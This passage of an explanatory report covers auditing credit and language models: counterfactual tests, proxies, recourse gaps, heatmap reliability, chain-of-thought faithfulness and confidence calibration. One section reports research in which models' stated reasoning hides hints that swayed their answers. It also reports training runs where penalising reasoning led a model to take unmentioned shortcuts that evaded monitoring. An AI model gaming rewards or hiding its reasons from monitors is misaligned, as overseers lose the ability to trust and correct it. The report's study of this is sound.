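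The auditors then have to check whether the gap could be due to chance. With 100 self-employed borrowers, the 30% refusal rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so chance is an unlikely cause of a 20-point gap. If the model had refused three of only 10 self-employed borrowers, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A gap too large to be chance is a bad result, but if a group is too small to judge, the auditors should report the result as unknown rather than as a pass.

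### From a surprising case to a tested cause

Next, the auditors explain the model's predictions for the 30 self-employed borrowers it would have wrongly refused. Suppose the Shapley values show that months since the last missed payment lowered most of these borrowers' scores more than any other feature. This would be a bad result if the analysts had expected that feature to matter little. It would also be bad if two suitable methods gave different top features, because the auditors wouldn't know which one to investigate.

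Auditors need to turn an explanation into a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong. "The model is unfair to the self-employed" is too vague. A better hypothesis is that many self-employed people have no missed payments on record and that the software enters 0 months for them. If so, these 30 borrowers should have a 0 in that field, and replacing it with a more suitable value should reverse most of the refusals. If the auditors can't think of a result that would count against their hypothesis, they need to make it more specific.

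Testing for a data error takes minutes, but testing for a suspected shortcut requires new data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The networks had an AUC of 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when half the images of each animal had the watermark. Networks trained on evenly distributed watermarks had an AUC of 0.89 on both test sets. In a second experiment, the shortcut was the brightness of the whole image, and the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64. A drop like this is a warning sign, and it appears even when the shortcut has no particular location in the image.

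New data don't help if they contain the same pattern. In data from a second hospital that also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, asthma would again have appeared to lower risk. A test would need asthmatic patients who had not received that care. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising treatment to collect such data is usually unethical. In such cases, auditors have to rely on what doctors know about how the data were produced.

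Retraining is another way to test a hypothesis. The team removes the suspected feature, or balances it across the classes, and compares the old and new models on data where the shortcut fails. If the new model does much better, the hypothesis is probably right.

### Recording the finding and checking the fix

The audit record should include the hypothesis, the cases that led to it, the model version, the test result and the chosen fix. The failed cases become tests for every later version, since retraining on the same data can bring the fault back.

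A fix can improve the explanation without improving the model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing in images with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in one corner. They then compared two kinds of fix. One penalised the network during training if its explanations highlighted areas outside the clothing. This raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. The other changed the training images, for example by showing the clothing alone, and improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked less well for a tint over the whole image, because cutting out the background leaves the tint on the clothing.

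After a successful repair, accuracy on the original test data often fell because the shortcut still worked on those data. A team that checked only those data might therefore reject a good fix. The worst result at this stage is that the explanation looks right but the model still makes the same errors.

### Changing only a protected attribute

The simplest counterfactual check is to change a protected attribute, such as race or sex, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the model uses the attribute directly.

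For an experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, its accuracy is 93.7%, slightly below the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes. A counterfactual test would immediately expose the model, because changing the race or sex of any Black man in the data reverses his prediction.

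Most lenders' models would pass this check because they don't contain the protected attribute, but they may contain a proxy, a feature that stands in for it. Suppose the lender adds a feature that subtracts 0.8 from z for applicants in certain postcodes, where 80% of an ethnic minority and 10% of everyone else live. This lowers z by an average of 0.64 for members of the minority and 0.08 for other people. An applicant with a z of 0.5 has an approval probability of 62%, but the same person in one of these postcodes has a z of −0.3 and a probability of 43%, so the lender refuses them.

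Changing this applicant's recorded ethnicity would have no effect on the score, because ethnicity affects the score through the postcode, which the check holds fixed. To find proxies, auditors can test how well the model's features predict the protected attribute. They can also change the postcode itself and, if they have data on group membership, compare approval rates between groups.

People also have trouble recognising proxies in explanations. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people loan applications with a model's predictions. Some participants saw a model that used gender, and others saw one that used the applicant's university, where women's colleges acted as a proxy for gender. In the cases shown, both models predicted that 40% of women and 60% of men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. US anti-discrimination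 law has treated ratios below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Explanations that showed each feature's influence helped participants recognise that the model that used gender was unfair, but not that the one that used university was. Participants without explanations became more aware of the problem when the researchers told them both that the model was biased and which colleges were mostly for women. An audit report should therefore list how strongly each feature correlates with protected attributes, because the explanation won't show this.

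### Counting the features that recur

One counterfactual shows little about the model as a whole, so the auditors generate one for each of several hundred refused applicants and count how often each feature appears. The counts can show what the model's decisions usually depend on. The result is bad if the most frequent feature is one that the experts considered irrelevant or one that applicants can't change. Gomez and colleagues found the second problem with home equity loans, where average account age appeared in almost all of AdViCE's counterfactuals.

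They also noticed that the changes that turned refusals into approvals were not the reverse of those that turned approvals into refusals. This gives auditors another reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove there is a fault.

The count depends on how the program searches. With the spreads used earlier for the lender's applicants, card utilisation would appear in every refused applicant's nearest counterfactual, and income and months in none. The formula uses all three features, but moving utilisation by one typical spread changes z the most. If the auditors locked utilisation, income would appear in every counterfactual. They should repeat the count with a different distance measure and with the most frequent feature locked before drawing conclusions about the model.

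### Comparing the recourse that groups need

Suppose the lender's refused applicants have an average z of −0.9 in group A and −1.5 in group B. One point of card utilisation is worth 0.06, so they need to cut utilisation by an average of 0.9 / 0.06 = 15 points in group A and 1.5 / 0.06 = 25 points in group B, a gap of 10 points. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) defines this gap as the difference between the groups' average distances from the decision boundary, counting only refused applicants. For a black-box model, the auditors would have to compute a counterfactual for each refused applicant and average the results.

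*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) argues that averaging only over refused applicants can hide unfairness, because members of one group may be more likely to need recourse in the first place. The table adds invented refusal rates to show the difference this makes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average z of refused applicants | −0.9 | −1.5 |
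| Average cut in utilisation needed | 15 points | 25 points |
| Same result through income alone | 18 thousand more | 30 thousand more |
| Share of applicants refused | 20% | 40% |
| Average cut across all applicants | 3 points | 10 points |

Among refused applicants, group B's burden is about 1.7 times group A's. Across all applicants, it is more than three times as large.

Averages can also hide differences within a group. If half of group A's refused applicants needed a cut of 5 points and the other half needed 25, the average would still be 15. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) therefore includes a measure of how many people in each group can succeed within a fixed budget, which limits the size of the change. With a budget of 20 points, half of group A's refused applicants would succeed, but none of group B's would if they each needed a cut of 25.

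A gap doesn't prove that the model is unfair, because group B's applicants may be more likely to default. Ustun and colleagues allowed for this by comparing men and women with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. Recourse could still be harder for one sex than the other, even though the model didn't use gender. In the lender's formula, two applicants with the same z need the same cut in points, but the effort can differ. Repaying 1,500 takes 5% of a year's income for someone who earns 30,000 and 10% for someone who earns 15,000. A gap between the groups would be most worrying among applicants who would all have repaid, because the model would then be underrating group B.

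To find the cause, auditors can look for the training records that widen the gap most. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) proposes a way to identify these records for inspection and, if necessary, removal. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* proposes that builders limit the gap during training, although this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

### How well explanations confirm a suspected fault

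Gomez and colleagues distinguish verification, in which an analyst tests a hypothesis about a model, from exploration, in which the analyst has no hypothesis yet. Experiments with planted faults suggest that explanations help somewhat with verification and much less with exploration.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), every bird in the training images had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate at classifying backgrounds without animals, so it had learned to rely on the background. Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps from 15 methods with two standards for a correct heatmap, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The first standard allowed for how each method shades an empty background, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The second, stricter standard put all the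 importance on the background and none on the animal. On that standard, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08, including the one that had scored 0.98 on the first.

Two papers report similar successes with shortcuts the researchers had planted. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) used explanations to locate, with an AUC of 0.92, a cough that a speech emotion model relied on. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined many heatmaps into a ranking of image parts, which clearly revealed a watermark once at least 15% of the zebra training images had one.

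However, explanations can highlight the same features in a sound model. The audio explanations gave the cough some importance even in a model trained on clean recordings, possibly because coughs did affect that model slightly. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays of hands and others to ignore it. They then scored how closely each network's heatmaps matched one that highlighted only the tag. Four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the networks that used the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for those that didn't. For dog photographs with the same kind of tag, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, so the heatmaps were hardly any help in telling a faulty network from a sound one.

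Clark and colleagues also found, using five methods and their watermark, that the heatmaps mostly reflected what stood out in the picture, much like a simple edge detector. Pixels under the watermark received about twice the average importance, whether or not the watermark was useful in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the network had been trained on informative or evenly distributed watermarks explained at most 3%. For networks trained without any watermarks, the watermark received even more importance.

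These results also weaken the evidence from the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, since a heatmap might highlight a bright object in a corner whether or not the network relied on it. The stronger evidence is that their pneumonia network did worse at a new hospital.

The most convincing test in the 2022 experiments was the one Adebayo and colleagues used to select their networks. They added the tag to images without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. This happened more than 85% of the time in the networks they classed as faulty and less than 10% of the time in the sound ones. Auditors who suspect a visible shortcut can run this counterfactual test themselves without a heatmap.

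### Why unknown faults are harder to find

A heatmap can only highlight a shortcut such as a hospital tag if the auditors choose an image that contains it. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look at dozens of images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from faulty and sound networks on images without the shortcut. For the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with one method and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other three. The heatmaps from those three methods did differ between the networks, but an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison, so wouldn't notice the difference.

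*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges their conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score to compare how well different types of explanation do this. A measurable difference between explanations is encouraging, but a person still has to notice it and understand what it means.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

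| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among participants who received no warning, those who saw explanations rated the faulty model 3, and those who saw only predictions rated it 4. The explanations made some people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that clearly rejected it had received the warning and could see how much the model relied on named concepts, including the shortcut. Someone had to suspect the shortcut beforehand to include it among those concepts.

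An earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues gave a slightly better result. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, it was 3 for both. Participants more firmly rejected models with other faults, such as wrongly labelled training data, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Heatmaps for wrongly labelled images looked much the same whether or not the model had learned from the wrong label.

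More information does not necessarily help people find a model's flaws. Correll and colleagues showed 83 people eight predictions from their bar exam model. Of the 28 who saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic facts about the model's origin, 12 reported a problem with race or gender. The share was lower in the groups that also saw accuracy figures, charts or similar candidates. This extra information was correct but irrelevant to the model's fairness. No participant worked out the model's complete rule, though it has only two conditions.

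The researchers on the pneumonia project found a fault they weren't looking for because they could read all of the model's rules, and the asthma rule looked wrong even to people without medical training. Auditors of a black-box model can train a transparent model on the same data and read all of it with domain experts. The black box may not have learned the same patterns, but the transparent model gives auditors specific hypotheses to test. This method suits loan applications much better than X-rays, where a readable model is harder to build and testing on data from a new hospital is the better safeguard.

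All of these experiments used honest explanations, but people can also design explanations to mislead an auditor. An audit therefore needs data on actual outcomes and access to the model itself.

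## Explaining the output of language models

A language model writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Companies that use one often lack both the access and the outcome data that an audit requires. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, financial firms generally can't afford to build their own, so they license one from a supplier that may be reluctant to explain how it works. Many tasks, such as summarising a complaint, also have no recorded correct answer. Singapore's financial regulator observed in 2024 a general lack of established methods for explaining such output, and US banking agencies left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance.

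Suppose the lender has a language model read the letter that comes with each application and answer "approve" or "refer", where "refer" sends the application to a credit analyst. The analyst wants to know why the model answered "refer" for a particular letter.

### Why methods for tabular models carry over badly

SHAP and LIME can treat each word of the letter as a feature. These methods change specific words and record how the prediction changes, as Dhaini and colleagues describe. A 300-word letter has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of words to keep or remove, so any sample covers almost none of them. Removing words also distorts the text more than replacing an income with the average distorts numerical data. Removing "never" from "I have never missed a payment" reverses its meaning, and removing "payment" leaves an incomplete sentence that no applicant would write.

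The output is also a problem, because an attribution method needs a number to divide up. If the answer is one word, the lender can use the probability of "approve", provided the supplier reveals it. A two-paragraph assessment has no equally useful number, because the probability of that exact text leaves out the same assessment in slightly different words. Dhaini and colleagues warn that findings from other kinds of data don't transfer directly to text, and some of the practitioners they interviewed found the usual methods impractical for larger models.

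The same prompt can produce different answers because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, the software draws each next word at random from the likely candidates. If the model approves a letter in 62% of runs, two runs of the identical letter will give different answers 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). An analyst who changed one fact, ran the prompt once and saw the answer flip would therefore have learned almost nothing. Reducing the randomness makes tests more repeatable, but it hides how close the decision was, and the results may not apply to the settings the lender uses.

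### Counterfactual prompts

Repeated runs make a simple experiment possible:

1. Run the original letter many times and count the approvals.
2. Change one fact, such as the applicant's name, and run the new version equally often.
3. Add a change that shouldn't matter and a change that should, for comparison.
4. Compare the differences with what chance alone would produce.

These are invented counts for one letter:

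| Version of the letter | Approvals in 100 runs | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, income of 30 thousand | 62 | | |
| Another name common in the same ethnic group | 60 | −2 | 6.9 |
| A name common in a different ethnic group | 48 | −14 | 7.0 |
| Original name, income of 48 thousand | 91 | +29 | 5.6 |

The income result shows that the test can detect an effect, and the second row shows that a new name alone makes little difference. The 14-point gap is two standard errors, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If the lender tried 20 names that made no difference, it should expect about one gap of that size by chance. With 400 runs of each version, the same gap would be four standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation.

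Running the same letter more times tests the model only on that letter. To find out whether the model treats a group worse in general, the lender should use many letters and several names, with fewer runs of each.

The edited letters also have to make sense. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that insert random words or let a language model make unrestricted edits. When they applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They also object that changing one thing at a time misses effects that depend on a combination. They instead used pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features. The lender could do the same with past applications, then use single edits to find which difference mattered.

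Counterfactual prompts are ready for routine use. They need no access to the model's internals, and they measure its behavior instead of relying on the explanations it generates. They don't show why a name affects the output, and a letter can still contain proxies, such as a school or a church, after the name is changed. A supplier can also update the model without the lender noticing, so the lender should keep the test letters and rerun them regularly.

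### Asking the model for its reasons

It is much quicker to ask the model why it wrote "refer". Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, a text known as the chain of thought. Either text can be unfaithful, because producing a plausible reason doesn't require the model to have used it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe a different test for each way in which the chain of thought can mislead:

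| What goes wrong | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Remove or corrupt some of the steps | The answer stays the same |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model performs worse |

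Most published figures on whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer come from tests that add a hint to the question. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. Among the 10,276 answers that the hints influenced, the share in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

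The type of hint also mattered. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the reasoning acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. This is a realistic problem for the lender, since a loan representative might add "this looks fine to me" to the prompt. The model could then approve the letter because of that comment, but cite the applicant's steady job in its reasoning and leave the comment out.

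Small differences between models mean little on this test, because Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a separate keyword count, terms related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers may simply be shorter and leave out most of the working. In either case, a reader who sees only the final answer misses much of the information about the hint.

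Mayne and colleagues measure something more useful to an analyst, which is whether a stated reason helps predict what the model will do next. They put records about income, heart disease, bank marketing and other subjects into words and asked 18 models for a decision and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the decision on a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is:

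(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 30% of the errors (0.06 / 0.20), so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and their explanations led to between 4 and 11 more correct predictions per 100 cases. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger.

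Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it swerved. In the income data, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter, and aren't hiding bias. They ran each prompt only once, so some of these failures may be random variation.

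A stated reason can contain useful information and still omit the decisive fact, so the two kinds of test don't necessarily contradict each other. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training that improves one measure of faithfulness doesn't consistently improve others. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families and found that unfaithful reasoning occurred mostly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. Sorting a short letter into "approve" or "refer" is probably one of these easy tasks.

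### Training that hides the reasons

Developers can make a model's stated reasons worse by trying to improve them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

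Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run, not part of any product, with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

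If a lender fine-tuned a language model by rewarding explanations that never mention ethnicity, the model might stop mentioning ethnicity but still use it in its decisions. To check whether the decisions had changed, the lender would need counterfactual prompts that vary only the applicant's ethnicity.

Newer models may be harder to check in this way. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought, and that Google called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging than its earlier models. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) expects the problem to grow as models become more capable, partly because they can do more without written reasoning. That conclusion rests on two indirect measures, which the study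 calls imperfect.

Reading the chain of thought is still worthwhile for catching misbehaviour, and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes it as effective for this. A monitor is useful if it flags suspicious behaviour often enough, but a refusal letter has to be right about one particular person. The lender should therefore treat the model's stated reason as a hypothesis to test. If the model writes that it referred the letter because of a gap in employment, an analyst can remove the gap and count the approvals again.

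The lender can also ask the model what change to the prompt would have reversed its answer, which is the approach in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The lender can easily check this explanation by making the change and rerunning the prompt.

### Reading internal activations

Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents many concepts as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rebuilds each activation h from a long list of directions dᵢ, using as few as possible. Training minimises:

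‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × Σ aᵢ

Here aᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of direction i. The first term is the error in reconstructing h, and the second penalises using many directions.

Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly as 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B, with strengths that add up to 2.8, or as 2 × C, with a strength of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when it uses C. A researcher then reads the texts in which C is strongest. If they are all about missed payments, the researcher labels C "missed payments". Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the autoencoder may find millions of directions.

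The label given to a direction in a model's activations is a guess, so researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing the direction and observing how the output changes. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a direction it had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and Claude 3 Sonnet began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the direction influenced the output, but it does not establish that the direction explains any particular answer.

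Activations can also reveal what a chain of thought leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work that used activations to show that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning.

Examples of company use with a measured benefit are rare, and the best-known one involves detection. In 2025 the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the start-up Goodfire described a filter that uses the output of a sparse autoencoder to detect personal data in customers' messages. They reported that it did better than asking the same model directly whether a message contained personal data. Goodfire sells this kind of technology, so an independent test would be more convincing. Also in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler classifier trained directly on the activations. They then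 gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A lender that wants such a filter should therefore build the simple classifier first and compare the two on new messages. Both versions require access to the activations, which suppliers of commercial models don't normally give their customers. Reading activations to explain individual decisions is still at the research stage.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

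Many companies connect a language model to their own files. A search program finds passages relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer with a reference after each statement. If a loan representative asks which applicants need a second review, the answer can link to the relevant paragraph of the lending policy. The representative can read that paragraph in a few seconds, so this is the easiest explanation in this section for a non-specialist to check.

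A reference can still be wrong, so reviewers check a sample of answers. Suppose the references fully support 170 of the 200 factual statements in the sample (85%), and 225 of the 250 references support the statement they follow (90%). The lender needs both figures, because a model that gave one correct reference and left its other statements without any would score 100% on the second.

Early commercial systems did badly on this test. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that, across four of them, references fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of references supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are now old, and searching one company's policies is an easier task, so the lender should test its own system.

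A model may cite the correct paragraph without having used it to answer. It might have learned a common lending rule in training and then attached a paragraph that happens to agree. The lender can test this by editing a copy of the document. If the policy requires a second review above 50 thousand, a tester changes the threshold to 60 thousand and asks the question again several times. If the model still answers 50 thousand, it isn't relying on the document and will probably get the rule wrong when the policy changes.

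Source tracing is ready for routine use in answering questions about documents, as long as someone checks samples. It doesn't help much with the letter, because a link to the lending policy can't show how an applicant's circumstances affected the model's output.

### Language models as narrators

A language model can also explain another model's predictions. For example, a lender can compute Shapley values or a counterfactual for its credit formula, give the results to the language model, and ask it for a paragraph that a customer can understand. The reasons then come from a method that the lender can test, and the language model only puts them into words.

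A language model should be given the computed values when it is asked to explain a prediction. In *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) gave language models examples of another model's inputs and outputs and asked which feature mattered most. The language models were right about 72% of the time. Newer models may do better, but refusal letters should not be based on a guess when the correct calculation takes a fraction of a second.

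Narration adds errors of its own. A fluent but faulty account of the refused applicant's Shapley values might read: "Your high card utilisation suggests that you are struggling with debt, and your income halved your chances." The formula contains nothing about struggling with debt. The claim about income probably comes from misreading its −0.5 on the z scale, which is worth only 11 percentage points here. The account also omits the comparison with the average applicant. The main danger with a counterfactual is that narration turns "45% would have been enough, with everything else unchanged" into "reduce it to 45% and we will approve you".

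Software can catch some of these mistakes. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) uses a second language model to extract the features in each narrative, along with their order, direction and values, and then compares these with the original table. The paper's tests still found invented content. The comparison can't easily catch a false cause such as "struggling with debt", because the table has no entry for it.

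If the lender checks 200 narratives and finds errors in six, 10,000 refusals a year would produce 300 faulty letters at that rate. Even 300 narratives in a row without an error would only show that the true error rate is probably below 1%. A template is the better choice for refusal letters because it inserts fixed wording such as "card utilisation" in the right place without such mistakes, and American lenders only have to name the principal reasons. Narration is more suitable for internal summaries, where an analyst has the original table next to the text.

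### What a firm can use now

| Option | Access needed | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompts | Ability to run the model many times | Routine use |
| Tracing answers to documents | The company's documents and a sample of answers | Routine use, with checks on samples |
| Narrating SHAP values or counterfactuals | The computed values | Internal use with review; templates for refusal letters |
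| The model's stated reasons | The final answer, and ideally the full chain of thought | Useful for hypotheses and monitoring; not reliable as the reason for a decision |
| Sparse autoencoders | The model's activations | Research, apart from a few detection tasks |

The lender can avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract facts from the letter, such as the applicant's income and the date of their last missed payment, along with the sentence that contains each one. An analyst can check these against the letter, and the credit formula then computes the score. Young describes a similar method, by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into program code and the code produces the answer. The code's steps are faithful by construction, although the translation can still be wrong.

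This doesn't work for tasks that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as judging whether a complaint is justified. It takes little work for the loan letter, and it gives the applicant a reason that the lender can verify.

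## How explanations change users' confidence in predictions

A loan representative who reads that high card utilisation lowered an applicant's score may become more confident that the refusal was right. That is useful if the applicant would have defaulted, but harmful if they would have repaid. Researchers often present higher confidence or trust as a benefit of explanations, so it matters what each experiment measured and whether the model's predictions justified the extra confidence.

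### What the studies measure

Researchers use several measures, and a gain on one often doesn't come with a gain on another:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User confidence | A rating of how sure the person is of a prediction or of their own decision | Whether the prediction was right |
| Stated trust | Agreement with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" | Whether the person would follow the model |
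| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation itself | Whether the person learned anything from it |
| Perceived understanding | The person's own view of how well they understand the model | Whether they do |
| Tested understanding | The person predicts what the model will do in new cases | Whether the model is any good |

Reliance differs from all of these because it is behaviour. Someone can distrust a model and still follow it, for example because they have no time to check.

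### Calibration

A person's confidence is well calibrated if it is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. Suppose a lender's staff rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 7, and the model is right in 75% of cases. The lender tries two explanations:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when the model is right | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
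| Confidence when the model is wrong | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.25 |

Staff are more confident on average with Explanation A, but it also makes them more confident in the model's wrong predictions. Explanation B is much better because it helps them distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones, though it would have ranked second in a study that reported only average confidence.

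In theory, an explanation can lower users' confidence in a wrong prediction by showing that it conflicts with what they know. If a system gives a job applicant a low score because of missing experience, but the CV lists ten years of it, the reader should start to doubt the score. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested for this effect in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, in which 218 people judged six job applicants with the help of algorithmic scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. The inaccurate scores violated people's expectations and lowered their trust, but explanations didn't strengthen that reaction. People who received explanations made judgments closer to the inaccurate scores.

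### Showing the model's confidence instead

A simpler way to help users calibrate their trust is to show them the model's confidence. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared this with showing an explanation. Participants guessed whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction, saw some information from the model, and chose whether to keep their answer or use the model's.

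Zhang and colleagues mainly measured reliance, as how often participants switched to the model's prediction, because earlier work suggested that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. They picked equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence, between 50% and 100%, to see whether people switched more often when the model's confidence was higher.

In the first experiment, 72 people took part in eight versions of the task. Those who saw the model's confidence switched more often when it was above 80%, with little difference below that. Those who didn't see it switched at about the same rate at every confidence level. The effect appeared even when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction.

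The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart of Shapley values. The switching rate stayed flat, much as it had with no extra information. One likely reason is that the chart doesn't show the model's confidence directly. A representative reading the refused applicant's chart would have to subtract 11, 28 and 9 points from the average applicant's 77% to get 29%, and few people will do that for every case.

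Only nine people saw the charts, and the analysis compared them with two other groups of nine. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that showing the model's confidence helps, but weak evidence that explanations don't. Better calibration didn't make the final answers more accurate, partly because people struggled with the same cases as the model.

Showing a model's confidence works only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their model. A lender should do the same before displaying confidence scores, since many classifiers are poorly calibrated.

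### Explaining why the model is confident

A user may want to know why a model's confidence in a prediction is high or low. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) explains this with counterfactuals that change the model's confidence but not its decision.

Confidence was measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two possible outcomes, or |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of approval. For the lender's refused applicant, p is 29%, so the gap is 42 percentage points. If the applicant's card utilisation had been 50% instead of 60%, p would have been 42.6% and the gap about 15 points. The lender would still have refused them, but much less confidently. A user could easily mistake the 42-point gap for a 42% chance that the refusal was right, and so doubt the decision too much, because the model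 gives refusal a probability of 71%.

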